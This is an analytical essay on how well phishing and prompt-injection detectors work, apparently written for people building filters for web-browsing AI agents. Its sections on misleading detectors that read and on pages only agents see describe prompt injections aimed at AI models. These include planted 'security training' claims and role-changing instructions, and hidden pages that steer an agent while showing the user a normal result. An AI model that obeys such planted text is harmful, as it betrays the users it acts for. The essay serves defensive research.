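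Some newer detectors are themselves agents that investigate a page. *MemoPhishAgent* (Chen, Kafai and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Amazon uses on about 60,000 high-risk addresses a week. It can read the page, inspect the screenshot or single images, search the web and follow links, and it consults its records of similar cases. Its detection rate in use is 91.4%. On two public test sets with equal numbers of phishing and harmless pages, it caught 98.6% and 93.6% of the phishing. Its overall accuracy was 93.0% and 82.8%, so it wrongly flagged about 12% and 28% of the harmless pages. Amazon can tolerate this because it sends flagged addresses to outside services for a second check. An agent in the middle of a purchase would need a quick second check of its own.

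Another such system, *TraceScope* (Zhang, Reber and colleagues, 2026), errs in the opposite direction. One agent clicks through a site like an ordinary visitor, and a second agent judges the recording. On 708 addresses, 94% of its alarms were correct, but it missed 22% of the phishing pages. It is intended for pages that a faster filter or a user has already flagged as suspicious.

In Amazon's tests, URLTran, a much simpler model that sees only the text of the address, had the highest accuracy on the public benchmarks. But its detection rate fell to 80% on suspicious links collected from social media. Many of those links used address shorteners or pages on services such as Google Sites, where the address looks the same whether the page is legitimate or phishing.

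### What an attacker can't fake cheaply

URLTran's performance drops because a phisher can change the text of an address for free. The invented bank address from earlier scored 88.1%. If the phisher shortens it to `www.quietmeadow.example`, removing the long host name and the word "confirm", the score drops to 18.2%. That change takes a few seconds. The phisher could get exactly the same drop by keeping the text and moving to an older domain on a commercial host, but that would take money, patience or a break-in.

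Shortening the address by dropping the bank's name makes the phishing page less convincing to people who read the address, because the name was there to reassure them. If an agent pays little attention to the address, the phisher loses nothing by shortening it.

Whittaker and colleagues similarly note that a phisher can write a misleading address, but the records that connect the domain to a computer have to be accurate, or victims can't reach the page. Ma adds that phishers find it hard to get an old registration date and can't control whether a site is on a blocklist. By contrast, the classifier treated a ".org" domain as a sign that a site was legitimate, though anyone could buy one for $10 a year.

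The features that are hardest to fake aren't necessarily the most accurate in a test. In Ma's experiments, the text of the address did slightly better than the host features, with an error rate of 1.9% compared with 2.3%. But those phishers weren't trying to evade this classifier. Once they do, the text features, which are easier to fake, will probably lose their value first.

Marchal and colleagues built this idea into their classifier. They separated the parts of a page that its owner controls from those that probably belong to someone else, such as links to the real bank. Within each address, they also separated the registered domain, which the owner must get from a registrar, from the parts the owner can fill in freely. They argued that comparing these groups would make the classifier harder to fool, because a phisher can't rewrite all of them.

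Costly features also have weaknesses. The most common false alarms in Ma's data were legitimate sites that shared a network with malicious ones. Phishers can also use someone else's reputable host instead of paying for one. The malicious addresses that Ma's classifier missed included hacked sites, free hosting services and redirection services. In 2010, Google's engineers expected the administrators of popular sites to remove phishing pages quickly enough to limit the damage. Sixteen years later, Zhang and colleagues report that large campaigns regularly put their forms on trusted services such as Google Forms to get past domain reputation checks.

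### Source and destination when the target is an agent

In a prompt injection, the attacker can choose every word, and even a few words can mislead a language model judging them. In *ClaimMirage*, Chiba, Nakano and Koide (2026) put phrases such as "not-phishing" into made-up domain names that imitated real brands. In one setup, this cut a model's alert rate by 45 percentage points compared with similar neutral phrases, even though the prompt included the brand's real domain. A filter that looks only at the wording is therefore relying on the feature an attacker can change most easily.

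The attacker has a harder time changing two other facts, the source of the text and the destination of anything the agent's next action would send. The software around the agent can record both without using the language model, so persuasive wording doesn't alter the record.

The fake restructuring email that OpenAI reproduced shows why the destination matters. The attacker could have worded the request to send employee data to an outside system in many ways, but the data is useless to them unless it goes somewhere they can read it. An action check could cover whether the user has ever sent anything to that system, how old its domain is and who runs it. It would need to cover more than the domain, since an attacker could collect the data with a Google Form as easily as a phisher collects passwords with one.

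The agent sent the resignation letter to the user's own chief executive, so the destination would reveal nothing suspicious. The instruction to resign came from an outside email and not from the user, and that source reveals the attack.

A domain name often doesn't show who wrote the content on a page. An attacker can hide instructions in a customer review on a real shop's site, for example. Google's phishing classifier faced a version of this problem in 2009. It skipped 2,778 popular sites that engineers had approved by hand, and they approved only sites that didn't host arbitrary content from users. A shopping agent can't avoid sites that host user content, so its filter would have to distinguish the parts of a page that the shop wrote from those that came from customers or advertisers.

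Scam content is harder to catch this way. When an agent buys a television from a fraudulent shop with an invented name, the shop supplies the description and receives the payment, just as in an honest sale. Source and destination match, and there is no brand to check them against. The remaining evidence is the kind that early classifiers used, such as the age of the domain and the network it runs on, along with whatever the payment company knows about the account that receives the money.

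## Why do detectors with high test scores catch less in use?

Researchers often report accuracies close to 99% for phishing detectors. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threat Detection* (2025) reports that three standard models got at least 99.9% of 3,000 test items right, and warns that results this clean "should raise eyebrows". But a field study reported that Chrome's built-in classifier caught only 14% of the phishing pages it scored.

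### Chrome's classifier in the field

*Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing* (Pourmohamad, Wirsz and colleagues, 2024) followed this classifier from 2019 to 2023. The classifier runs on the user's device and is separate from the server-side classifier that fills Google's blocklist. Chrome downloads a model and a threshold from Google, then scores each page on its address, code and wording. A second model, added during the study, compares the page's appearance with known phishing designs. If a score passes its threshold, Chrome warns the user and sends the page's address and features to Google, where a server determines whether to add the page to the blocklist.

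In May 2020, the researchers opened 300 verified phishing sites from PhishTank. The classifier never produced a score for 34% of them, most often because the model had failed to load. It flagged 14% of the rest, or about 9% of all 300. The paper is inconsistent about this figure. A chart shows that 96% of pages were missed that month, while another passage gives 14% as the newest model's detection rate. Either way, the classifier missed at least 86% of the pages it scored.

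The study didn't measure false alarms, so we can't tell how much detection Google gave up to keep them rare. Chrome has about three billion users, which is a good reason to set a strict threshold.

### From a score to a blocklist entry

A separate experiment tested whether Chrome's detections led to blocklist entries. The researchers built harmless imitations of phishing sites, put each on a new domain, opened them in Chrome and watched the blocklist for seven days. In April 2023 they reported none of the sites to Google, so any entry had to start with the browser.

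| Type of site | Chrome protection | Listed within seven days |
|---|---|---:|
| Login form, random address | Standard | 18 of 35 |
| Login form, brand-like address | Standard | 16 of 35 |
| Login form, random address | Enhanced | 23 of 35 |
| Login form, cloaked | Standard | 1 of 35 |
| Login form, cloaked | Enhanced | 3 of 35 |
| No login form | Standard | 0 of 35 |
| No login form | Enhanced | 0 of 35 |

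The first row is the 51% the researchers report for uncloaked sites, although with 35 sites the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 67%. Listing was also slow, with none of the sites on the blocklist within half an hour and only 10% within an hour.

The sites without a login form asked visitors to scan a QR code or do something else before a form appeared. Google listed none of the 70, and the researchers suspect that the classifier depends too much on login forms. A fraudulent checkout page might go undetected for the same reason, but they didn't test one.

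The 51% isn't comparable with the 14%, because a listing requires Google's server to confirm what the browser flagged. In the 2020 version of the experiment, the server recognised nearly all the phishing pages that were reported to it, but the process failed when Chrome had to find them. Google listed 310 of the 315 sites that the researchers reported, but only one of the 175 that they left for Chrome to find. The researchers told Google about the findings in February 2021, and its Chrome team agreed with them and said it was working on improvements.

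### Test sets that are too easy

Dalton, Pargi and colleagues (2025), in *PhreshPhish*, checked two older public phishing collections and had to discard 65.5% of the phishing pages in one and 43.8% in the other. In the first collection, nearly half of the "phishing" pages had titles such as "404 Not Found", often because the host had removed the page before the crawler arrived. Only 15% of the harmless pages had such titles, so a classifier could improve its score by flagging error pages.

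The harmless examples can also be too easy to tell from phishing. If they are mostly home pages, a classifier may learn to tell login pages from home pages rather than phishing pages from legitimate ones. *AI Powered Image Analysis for Phishing Detection* (2026) describes an earlier study of 90,000 addresses in which models trained on home pages flagged many legitimate login pages as phishing.

Detectors that compare logos catch less when their collections cover few brands. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, ran several of them on 451,514 real phishing pages. All did worse than in their original tests, and Phishpedia caught only 61%. Updating its logos raised this to 70%, and also excluding brands it had never learned brought it to 88%, so most of the shortfall came from missing brands and outdated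 logos.

Phishpedia also wrongly flagged 16% of 2,500 harmless pages. PhishIntention flagged none of them, but it caught only 52% of the phishing. The harmless pages were monthly copies of 100 websites, so one site wrongly flagged in every copy could add a percentage point to the false positive rate.

### Copies in the training data

Researchers train a classifier on one part of their data and test it on the rest. Many split the data at random, which works badly for phishing because attackers reuse their material. A phishing kit, a ready-made package of website files, can produce hundreds of nearly identical pages. If some of these pages end up in the training data and others in the test data, the classifier only has to recognise near-copies of pages it was trained on.

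Hakim, Afzal and colleagues (2026), in *CyberCane*, found an extreme case in a recent collection of emails, many of which were language-model rewrites of a common original. After a random split, 96% of the test emails had another version in the training data. Exact copies are also common. *A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline for Phishing and Threat Classification* (2026) rejected one public dataset of addresses because 47.6% of its rows were duplicates.

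A time-ordered split, with older items for training and newer ones for testing, removes many of the copies. It also matches how people use a detector, since they can't train it on next month's attacks. In *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026), near-duplicates made up about 18% of test items under a random split and 2.3% under a time-ordered one. Accuracy fell from 45% to 21%. Losing the copies and facing newer malware both contributed to that drop, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Dalton and colleagues order their data by time, then remove any test page that closely resembles a training page.

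A harsher test is to train a detector on one dataset and test it on another. Mia, Derakhshan and Pritom (2024) did this in *Can Features for Phishing URL Detection Be Trusted Across Diverse Datasets?*, using two public datasets and the 20 features common to both.

| Training data | Tested on the first dataset | Tested on the second dataset |
|---|---:|---:|
| First dataset | 92% | 51% |
| Second dataset | 59% | 93% |
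| Both | 91% | 92% |

Half of the second test set was phishing, so 51% is no better than random guessing. The 59% on the other test set is lower than the 65% that calling every address harmless would have scored. One likely cause is that the same feature behaves differently in the two datasets. For example, the share of pages in Google's search index differs greatly between them. Training on both datasets fixed the problem for those two, but it doesn't show how well the model would do on a third.

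### Drift in attacks and in ordinary mail

Even a clean test measures performance only for the period its data covers. Attacks and ordinary pages change over time, which is called drift, and classifiers become less accurate as a result. Fernando and Komninos (2026), in *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift*, trained a random forest on web addresses from 2016. It detected 86.3% of the phishing in the 2016 data, but only 56.2% in data from 2019 and 56.9% in data from 2024. Its false positive rate rose from 10.8% to between 19% and 33%.

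I doubt age explains the whole drop. The model did better on the 2021 data (65.9%) than on the 2019 data, and the years come from different public collections, so the comparison between years is partly another cross-dataset test.

Other studies found much less decay. The page classifier in *HTMLPhish* (2019) fell from 98% to 93% accuracy on later data without retraining. *PP3D* (2025) reports that its detector, which examines screenshots of scam pages, caught 97.8% of attacks collected well after training, at a 1% false positive rate. But the harmless test images came from the same collection run as the harmless training images, so only the attacks were new.

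Changes in harmless material can do more damage than changes in attacks. Hakim and colleagues set several email classifiers to flag 1% of the legitimate mail in older public collections. On newer mail, the same classifiers flagged 20.2% to 22.9% of legitimate messages. At those rates, a hospital that receives 10,000 legitimate emails a day would get more than 2,000 false alarms a day instead of 100.

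The classifiers could still rank phishing above legitimate mail, but their thresholds were now wrong. The researchers suggest that phishing looks similar everywhere because one campaign reaches many organisations, while each organisation's legitimate mail is different. They built a detector that scores emails only by their similarity to known phishing and by fixed rules. It kept false alarms down to 5.4%, still five times the intended rate, while catching 86.4% of the phishing. An organisation that can label enough of its own legitimate mail would do better to use that mail to set the threshold.

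### Half a second on the user's device

Chrome's classifier also works under limits most research detectors don't face. If it can't extract a page's features within 500 milliseconds, it stops. It uses only information the browser already has, so it can't look up who registered the domain or when. A lookup would take time and could reveal the user's browsing to another company.

These limits exclude many of the detectors with the best published results. In the tests by Ji and colleagues, PhishIntention took 0.24 seconds per page, but VisualPhishNet took 2.3 seconds and DynaPhish, which searches Google for the brand, took 13 seconds. PhishZoo took 16 minutes. Pourmohamad and colleagues reviewed 25 papers from 2018 to 2023 and concluded that most proposed defences were unsuitable for a browser.

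A filter for an agent is less constrained, because an agent can tolerate short delays. If the agent's language model runs on a company's servers, the page's contents already go there, so a filter on the same servers wouldn't expose them to anyone new.

### How many alarms are right?

Many test sets contain far too much phishing. Dalton and colleagues point out that the researchers behind Phishpedia and two other well-known detectors tested them on sets that were half phishing. This has little effect on the detection rate or the false positive rate, but it makes precision, the share of alarms that are right, look much better than it would be in use. If *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false positive rate and *b* the base rate, then

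precision = *d* × *b* / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

Suppose 100 pages in a million are malicious, and a detector has a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. It catches 90 of the malicious pages but also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are correct. On a test set that was half phishing, 99.9% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

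The detector would need a false positive rate of about one in 11,000 for half of its alarms to be right. With Google's server-side classifier, which wrongly flagged one page in 9,000 in 2009, about 45% of the alarms would be right.

Dalton and colleagues measured the same effect by changing the share of phishing in their benchmark. They set each detector to catch 90% of the phishing pages:

| Share of pages that are phishing | Alarms that were right, fine-tuned model | Alarms that were right, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
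|---:|---:|---:|
| 24% | 97% | 94% |
| 5% | 86% | 79% |
| 1% | 54% | 41% |
| 0.1% | 16% | 7% |
| 0.05% | 9% | 4% |

The fine-tuned model, a text model the researchers trained on their own data, was the best of the four they tried. Solving the formula for its false positive rate gives about 0.75% in both the 24% row and the 1% row. The detector was equally good in both cases and only the mixture of pages changed. The benchmark leaves out some of the easiest phishing pages, so the model might do slightly better on ordinary traffic. Gemini 2.5 Pro had no special training for the task, and newer models may do better too.

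### Fifty pages per task

An agent can read many pages in one task, and a false alarm on any of them may stop it. If a filter has a false positive rate of *f*, and its mistakes are independent of each other, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* harmless pages is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If an agent reads 50 pages per task, a filter with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly stop about 39% of tasks. A rate of 0.1% would wrongly stop about 5%. To keep wrongly stopped tasks below 1%, the filter could flag no more than about one harmless page in 5,000.

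The developer could have the agent ask the user instead of stopping. But if one page in 10,000 is malicious, the filter in the earlier example would give the user about 50 false alarms and four or five real ones over 1,000 tasks. The user would probably learn to click through both.

The formula assumes that false alarms are independent, but they tend to cluster on certain kinds of page, so it usually overestimates how many tasks they affect. The tasks they do affect may fail every time, though.

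### False alarms from prompt-injection detectors

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, measured how often injection detectors flag the harmless data that agents work with. Two sets of simulated tasks supplied the data. AgentDojo covers office work, travel and banking, and τ-bench covers customer service. Liu replayed the correct steps of each task without any attack and recorded every tool output, meaning the data that a tool such as a calendar search returns to the agent. Any alarm was therefore false. These are five of the fifteen detectors:

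| Detector | Ordinary text flagged | AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks blocked | τ-bench outputs flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ProtectAI v2 | 3.8% | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% |
| PIGuard | 9.4% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.1% | 0.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

In one banking task, the tool replied "Password updated.", and PIGuard gave that reply the maximum score of 1.00. Raising the threshold can't fix a mistake like that. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) reports that other detectors also scored many harmless prompts so high that no change of threshold would have let them through.

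The AgentDojo tasks are short, averaging 3.5 outputs each. At that length, the formula predicts that ProtectAI v2 would block 71% of them and Prompt Guard 2 would block 2%, close to what Liu measured. It also predicts 71% for PIGuard, but the actual figure was 60%, presumably because PIGuard's false alarms cluster more.

False alarms would be much more likely to stop longer tasks. At a false positive rate of 0.6%, Prompt Guard 2 would wrongly stop about 26% of tasks with 50 outputs. That rate is very uncertain because it is based on two false alarms among 339 outputs. Horizon-Labs had no false alarms on AgentDojo, but its true rate could still be 0.9%, which would stop 36% of such tasks. Prompt Guard 2 had no false alarms on the 1,533 outputs from τ-bench, but its true rate there could still be 0.2%, which would stop about 9%.

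Real web pages are also longer and messier than these outputs. *LongPIBench* (2026) found that Prompt Guard 2 flagged 41% of long, harmless documents in a résumé-screening task, 75% in a paper-reviewing task and 95% in an email-summary task. Several other detectors flagged everything. Two of the detectors that raised no false alarms on the résumés and papers also missed every attack. I don't know why Prompt Guard 2 did so much worse here than in Liu's test, but a shopping page is probably more like a long document than a one-line confirmation.

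Harmless text that contains instructions is another common source of false alarms. The defence in *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) flagged 5.7% of harmless retrieved texts, mostly ones with instruction-like language, such as technical documentation. At that rate, about 95% of tasks that retrieve 50 harmless texts would have at least one false alarm.

Some developers ask a general language model whether a text is an attack, and the wording of the question greatly affects the results. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested four versions of the question with the same model, and the false positive rate ranged from 1.4% to 18.9%. The version that caught the most attacks also flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails in one dataset.

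### Do injection benchmarks have the same faults?

Fomin combined 18 public datasets, and 47% of the resulting 105,000 texts were malicious. That mixture is reasonable for training, but precision measured on it would be a poor estimate of a detector's precision when guarding an agent that rarely encounters attacks.

Fomin also found that familiar sources inflate the scores. Classifiers trained and tested on texts from the same datasets reached an AUC of 0.996. (AUC is the chance that a random malicious item scores higher than a random harmless one.) When Fomin left one dataset out of training and tested on it, the AUC fell to 0.912. Six of the datasets contained only attacks and five contained only harmless text, so a classifier could often get the answer right just by recognising the source. On ordinary business emails from Enron, the false positive rate was 0.8% when other Enron emails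 were in the training data and 17.4% when they weren't. Much the same happened to the phishing classifiers when Hakim and colleagues moved them to newer mail.

Overlap with the training data explains one of the most misleading scores. With its threshold set for 1% false alarms, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in the BIPIA benchmark but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. Liu found 1,116 BIPIA inputs in PIGuard's training data. The attacks in the test weren't among them, so PIGuard hadn't simply memorised the answers, but they came from the same generator and appeared in the same kinds of emails and tables.

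The harmless examples in tests are often too easy as well. ProtectAI v2 wrongly flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but it flagged 30% or more of an agent's tool outputs, a problem that a test on ordinary prose would not have revealed. Neither Liu nor Fomin used a time-ordered split, so their results don't show how quickly these detectors lose accuracy over time.

Horizon-Labs caught more attacks than any other detector on both AgentDojo and τ-bench, with very few false alarms. Its developers trained it on inputs that resemble an agent's, and Liu found no overlap between the benchmarks and the training sets that were checked. Detectors with few false alarms on one of these benchmarks also tended to have few on the other, which suggests that false alarms are fairly predictable when the test data resembles an agent's inputs.

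Developers can collect that data by running their agent on ordinary tasks and checking every alarm, without inventing any attacks. But to show with 95% confidence that a filter flags fewer than one harmless page in 5,000, they would need about 15,000 harmless pages without an alarm.

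## How do phishers get past detectors?

Most of the test results so far come from attacks that were not designed to beat the detector being tested. A phisher who wants to beat a detector can hide the page from it, change the features it scores or, if it is a language model, manipulate it into giving the wrong answer.

### Hiding the page

Like any other visitor, a security crawler that checks a reported address sends the phisher's server its IP address, the name of its browser or crawler, and often the address of the page that linked to the site. The phisher can use this information to send the fake login form to likely victims and an error message to likely crawlers. This technique, called cloaking, works even against a perfect classifier, because the classifier never receives the phishing page.

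Oest, Safaei and colleagues (2018), in *Inside a Phisher's Mind*, studied 2,313 filter files from 1,794 phishing kits that were live in the first half of 2016. These files tell a web server which visitors to turn away. About 95% of the files blocked lists of IP addresses, and some also blocked visitors by the name of their network or software, or by the page they had come from. The files blocked Google most often, followed by PayPal and a long list of security and antivirus companies.

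Only 153 of the 2,313 files were distinct, because phishers reuse kits. Most were over a year old when phishers put them online, and many still blocked companies that had closed or merged. A crawler that often changed its IP address would get past filters like these. But the files alone couldn't show how well cloaking worked.

To measure that, Oest, Safaei and colleagues (2019), in *PhishFarm*, built 2,380 harmless imitations of PayPal pages, with PayPal's permission. They put each on a new domain and reported the sites to ten anti-phishing bodies. The main test, in July 2018, used 1,980 of the sites. One-sixth had no cloaking and the rest used one of five kinds. Doupé, in *Wild Wild Phish*, a talk by one of the researchers, gives the results:

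| | No cloaking | Cloaking |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sites where a crawler reached the phishing page | 97.4% | 61.4% |
| Sites that at least one browser blocked | 49.4% | 23.0% |
| Average time until blocking | 126 minutes | 238 minutes |

Cloaking cut the chance of a block by slightly more than half and nearly doubled the delay. Most, but not all, of the effect came from crawlers never reaching the page. Browsers blocked about half of the uncloaked sites that a crawler had reached. At the same rate, they would have blocked 31% of the cloaked sites, but they blocked only 23%. This may be because fewer crawlers reached each cloaked site, leaving fewer chances to recognise it.

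Some kinds of cloaking worked much better than others. No browser blocked the sites that opened only on phones, and the phone browsers in the test didn't show warnings anyway. Google never blocked the sites that opened only for desktop computers in the United States. Filter files like those in real phishing kits worked for about the first twelve hours, which is long enough for a typical attack to reach most of its victims.

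The anti-phishing bodies fixed some of these problems after the researchers reported them. *PhishTime*, a 2020 follow-up by Oest, Safaei and colleagues, found that blocklists took an average of 55 minutes to add plain phishing sites. Common evasion techniques raised this to as much as 2 hours 58 minutes and made detection up to 19% less likely.

Phishers also moved some cloaking from the server to scripts that run in the visitor's browser. According to *CrawlPhish* (Zhang, Oest and colleagues, 2021), the share of phishing sites with such scripts grew from 23% in 2018 to 34% in 2019. Some scripts check for technical differences between a crawler's browser and an ordinary one. Others show the phishing page only after the visitor completes a small task. In a test that Doupé describes, researchers reported 150 sites that required a task. Chrome and Opera blocked none of them, and Edge blocked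 21.

An earlier study cited in *PhishParrot* (2025) found some form of cloaking in 96.5% of 2,933 phishing kits. *PhishParrot* describes a crawler that uses a language model to work out what kind of visitor a suspicious site targets, then sets up its browser to look like that visitor's.

A detector can also avoid cloaking by running in the victim's browser, where the phisher has to show the phishing page. Chrome's built-in classifier does this. But Google's server has to confirm the browser's alarm before a site goes on the blocklist, and cloaking presumably hides the page from the server. That would explain why so few of the cloaked sites built by Pourmohamad and colleagues ended up on the list.

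### Changing the features

If the detector gets the real page, the phisher can still change what is on it. Chrome's classifier was easy to evade this way in 2016, because it was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, and because every Chrome user had a copy, which an attacker could study for as long as they liked.

Google tried to keep the features secret by storing only a hash of each one. A hash can't be turned back into the original word, but anyone can guess a word, compute its hash and check for a match. Liang, Su and colleagues, in *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion*, did this with large collections of text and web addresses. They recovered 815 of the 1,009 features, which let them reconstruct 1,807 of the classifier's 2,130 scoring rules, or 84.8%. They then altered 100 recent phishing pages from PhishTank until each scored below 0.5, the threshold for a warning, and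 Chrome opened all 100 without warning the user.

Their main example was a fake login page for Chase Bank. The table converts its scores back into the weighted total *z*:

| Version of the page | Total *z* | Odds of phishing | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | +6.57 | 713 to 1 | 0.9986 |
| With six harmless terms added | −0.95 | 0.39 to 1 | 0.2784 |
| With four suspicious terms disguised | −0.16 | 0.85 to 1 | 0.4591 |

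The six harmless terms lowered the total by about 7.5, or 1.25 each. Five terms of that size would have left the score at 0.57, still above the threshold, and the sixth took it below. The password field and the suspicious words were still on the page and added as much to the total as before, but the harmless terms outweighed them because a weighted sum doesn't limit how much harmless evidence can add up. Most pages needed fewer changes. On average, 3.7 added terms or 2.2 changes to the page's structure were enough.

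Liang and colleagues point out that a phisher can add words to a page to fool the classifier and hide them from the victim by giving them the same colour as the background. Google's engineers had expected evasion to be difficult, because they thought a page altered enough to fool the classifier would no longer look right to the victim.

A classifier with no negative weights would be immune to this kind of padding, because no feature could lower its score. But it would raise more false alarms, because negative weights also help clear legitimate login pages. Phishers could still evade it by removing or disguising suspicious words. In the experiment, changing at most five features in this way was enough for every page to evade detection.

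The attack defeated only the copy in the browser, so Google's servers could still have found the pages and put them on the blocklist. Google has since added the second model, which judges a page's appearance. But the weakness remains in any detector that attackers can get a copy of, and several prompt-injection detectors for agents are free to download.

### Do phishers need to be this clever?

Liang and colleagues suggested replacing the weighted sum with a deep neural network, whose internal features are much harder to interpret. But attackers may not need to interpret them. With a copy of the network, they can compute its gradients, which show how each small change to the input would affect the score, and then make the changes that lower it most. Hundreds of research papers use similar attacks. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) looked for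 evidence that criminals use them too and found none.

A security company gave researchers about 9,000 phishing pages that its deep-learning detector had been unsure about in July 2022. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers looked at a small number of the others and found simple tricks that phishers had known for decades.

Apruzzese and colleagues also examined a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector in as few attempts as possible. The winning team needed 320 attempts and the third-placed team 608, and both relied entirely on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team submitted its solution first, and the winners submitted theirs last. A criminal might well be better off with the faster method, even though it took almost twice as many attempts. Large services can also make repeated attempts harder. Facebook's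 spam system has four layers, and they explain that the first ones, which don't necessarily use machine learning, can stop most attacks before they reach the more complex models.

The 9,000 pages are not a fair sample of successful evasion, however. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes a commercial detector of this kind. It blocks pages that closely resemble a known brand's site but aren't that site, clears those with little resemblance, and sends only the uncertain ones to a person. Nobody would review a page that an attacker had altered well enough for the detector to confidently clear it. The sample is therefore good evidence that crude tricks often work, but it can't show that sophisticated ones are rare. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge they can't prove whether real attackers compute gradients.

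Crude tricks can also make a page look wrong to its intended victim. Draganovic and colleagues showed pages from such a review queue to 126 people without mentioning phishing. Most participants recognised some as suspicious, but the best-made pages fooled nearly everyone, including IT experts. The pages that get past the detector are therefore not always the most harmful.

Ji and colleagues found that removing the logo from a phishing page defeats detectors that match logos. These detectors rely on phishers needing the logo to imitate a brand, but a victim might still recognise the company from its name and the layout of the page. They also altered logos by computation, and alterations designed to fool one detector often fooled others, so an attacker may not need a copy of the detector they want to beat.

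### Misleading a detector that reads

A language model can identify the company a phishing page imitates without a logo, but it also reads the rest of the page, where the phisher may have included text written for the model.

In *Clouding the Mirror*, Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026) tested how well prompt injection works against such detectors. They built a fake login page for each of ten well-known brands, then made 2,000 versions by putting each of 25 messages in each of eight places, such as the page's title, a hidden comment or nearly invisible text. Without the messages, all four models they tested recognised all ten pages as phishing every time.

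The most effective messages gave an innocent explanation for the page, such as that a university had made it for security training. With a prompt that only asked whether the site was phishing, these messages succeeded 58% of the time against GPT-5 and 97% against Grok 4 Fast. Other messages gave the model a new role (one told it to reply as a police dog and write "Woof" instead of "true"), tried to provoke a refusal, asked for an enormous answer or interfered with the answer's format.

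The researchers compared the plain prompt with a more detailed one from earlier work and with their own defence, InjectDefuser. InjectDefuser labels everything from the page as untrusted, tells the model to ignore any instructions in it, supplies the brand's real domains when it can find them, and checks that the answer has the right format. The researchers also added messages to 25 real phishing pages, nine versions of each. In each cell below, the first number is the attack success rate on the constructed pages and the second is the rate on the real ones:

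| Model | Plain prompt | Detailed prompt | InjectDefuser |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 39.9% / 52.0% | 10.1% / 20.9% | 0.3% / 8.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 65.1% / 70.2% | 76.2% / 43.6% | 26.1% / 25.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% / 77.8% | 75.6% / 62.2% | 61.7% / 48.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7% / 67.1% | 55.4% / 45.3% | 36.7% / 20.4% |

The defence helped every model, but the 0.3% for GPT-5 is too optimistic for real use. On real phishing pages the rate was about thirty times as high, although GPT-5 had recognised all of them before the researchers added the messages. The researchers also didn't adjust the messages to get past InjectDefuser. All four models are old, and newer ones may resist better.

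Some of InjectDefuser's protection may come simply from making models more suspicious. On 250 legitimate but little-known sites, Gemma's false positive rate rose from 6.5% with the plain prompt to 25.2% with InjectDefuser, while GPT-5's barely changed, from 1.6% to 1.2%. The defence also took about three of the 14.7 seconds GPT-5 needed per site.

The success rates count every answer other than a valid "phishing" as a success, including refusals and broken formats. A developer could make some of these harmless by having the agent stop when an answer is missing. That would work well against a phisher, who gains nothing if the agent stops. But it would also let anyone who can post a review on an honest shop's page keep agents away by writing one that provokes a refusal.

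A phisher can add a sentence claiming that the site is for university training, much as phishers could add harmless words to get past Chrome's old classifier. The rest of the site can stay the same. The phisher doesn't need to reconstruct any scoring rules first, because the same sentence can mislead models from several companies.

Koide and colleagues searched real phishing sites and found no clear examples of prompt injection aimed at detectors. This fits the finding that phishers mostly use low-effort, familiar tricks. But if language-model detectors become common enough to cost them money, phishers could easily add prompt injection to their phishing kits, since it can take only a sentence.

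### Pages that only agents see

In ordinary cloaking, a site shows crawlers a harmless page and people the malicious one. An attacker targeting an AI agent can reverse this. *A Whole New World* (2025) describes a site that identifies agents by technical signs and sends them a separate page with a hidden prompt injection. The injection can also tell the agent to finish its original task, so the user sees a normal result. If the user opens the same address, the site shows them a harmless page.

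In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) measured how often popular sites treat agents differently. In October 2026 they visited 4,705 sites with ordinary browser settings, then again with the same settings under other names. When they used ChatGPT-User, the name of OpenAI's page fetcher, 74% of the sites returned the same page, 5% returned an altered page and 21% refused the request.

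Hardly any of the altered pages were aimed at AI. Requests using the name of a made-up research bot got altered pages on 2.9% of the sites, not far below the 3.2% to 4.6% for requests using the names of AI systems. Only four sites in the study addressed text to AI systems and left it out of the copy for ordinary browsers. Three offered documentation or notes for AI readers. The fourth, a major news publisher, added a bank's sponsored text to the pages it sent to AI systems, but not to those it sent to people or Google's search crawler.

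These are popular sites, which have little reason to attack their visitors, so the study doesn't show how common the technique is on malicious sites. The researchers also could copy only the agents' names, not their network addresses, so a site that checked both could have sent them the ordinary page. When they tested 326 pages with Anthropic's real fetcher, it received 77% of the pages that had blocked their imitation of it.

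### Which copy should the filter check?

A filter that fetches its own copy of a page faces the same problem as the crawlers in the *PhishFarm* experiment. The site may classify the filter as a security crawler or an ordinary person, and in either case it can return a harmless version. The filter approves that version, and the agent then opens the malicious one.

An input filter should therefore inspect exactly what the agent receives, whether that is screenshots or the page's code, including any text a person wouldn't see. It also has to check again whenever the page changes, because a script can load new text after the first check. This should be easier for an agent than it was for blocklist operators, since the agent's software already has the copy that needs checking.

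The filter must also be able to act on what it finds. If it sent each alarm to a server that fetched the page again for confirmation, a cloaked site could show the server a harmless page, as probably happened with Chrome's classifier.

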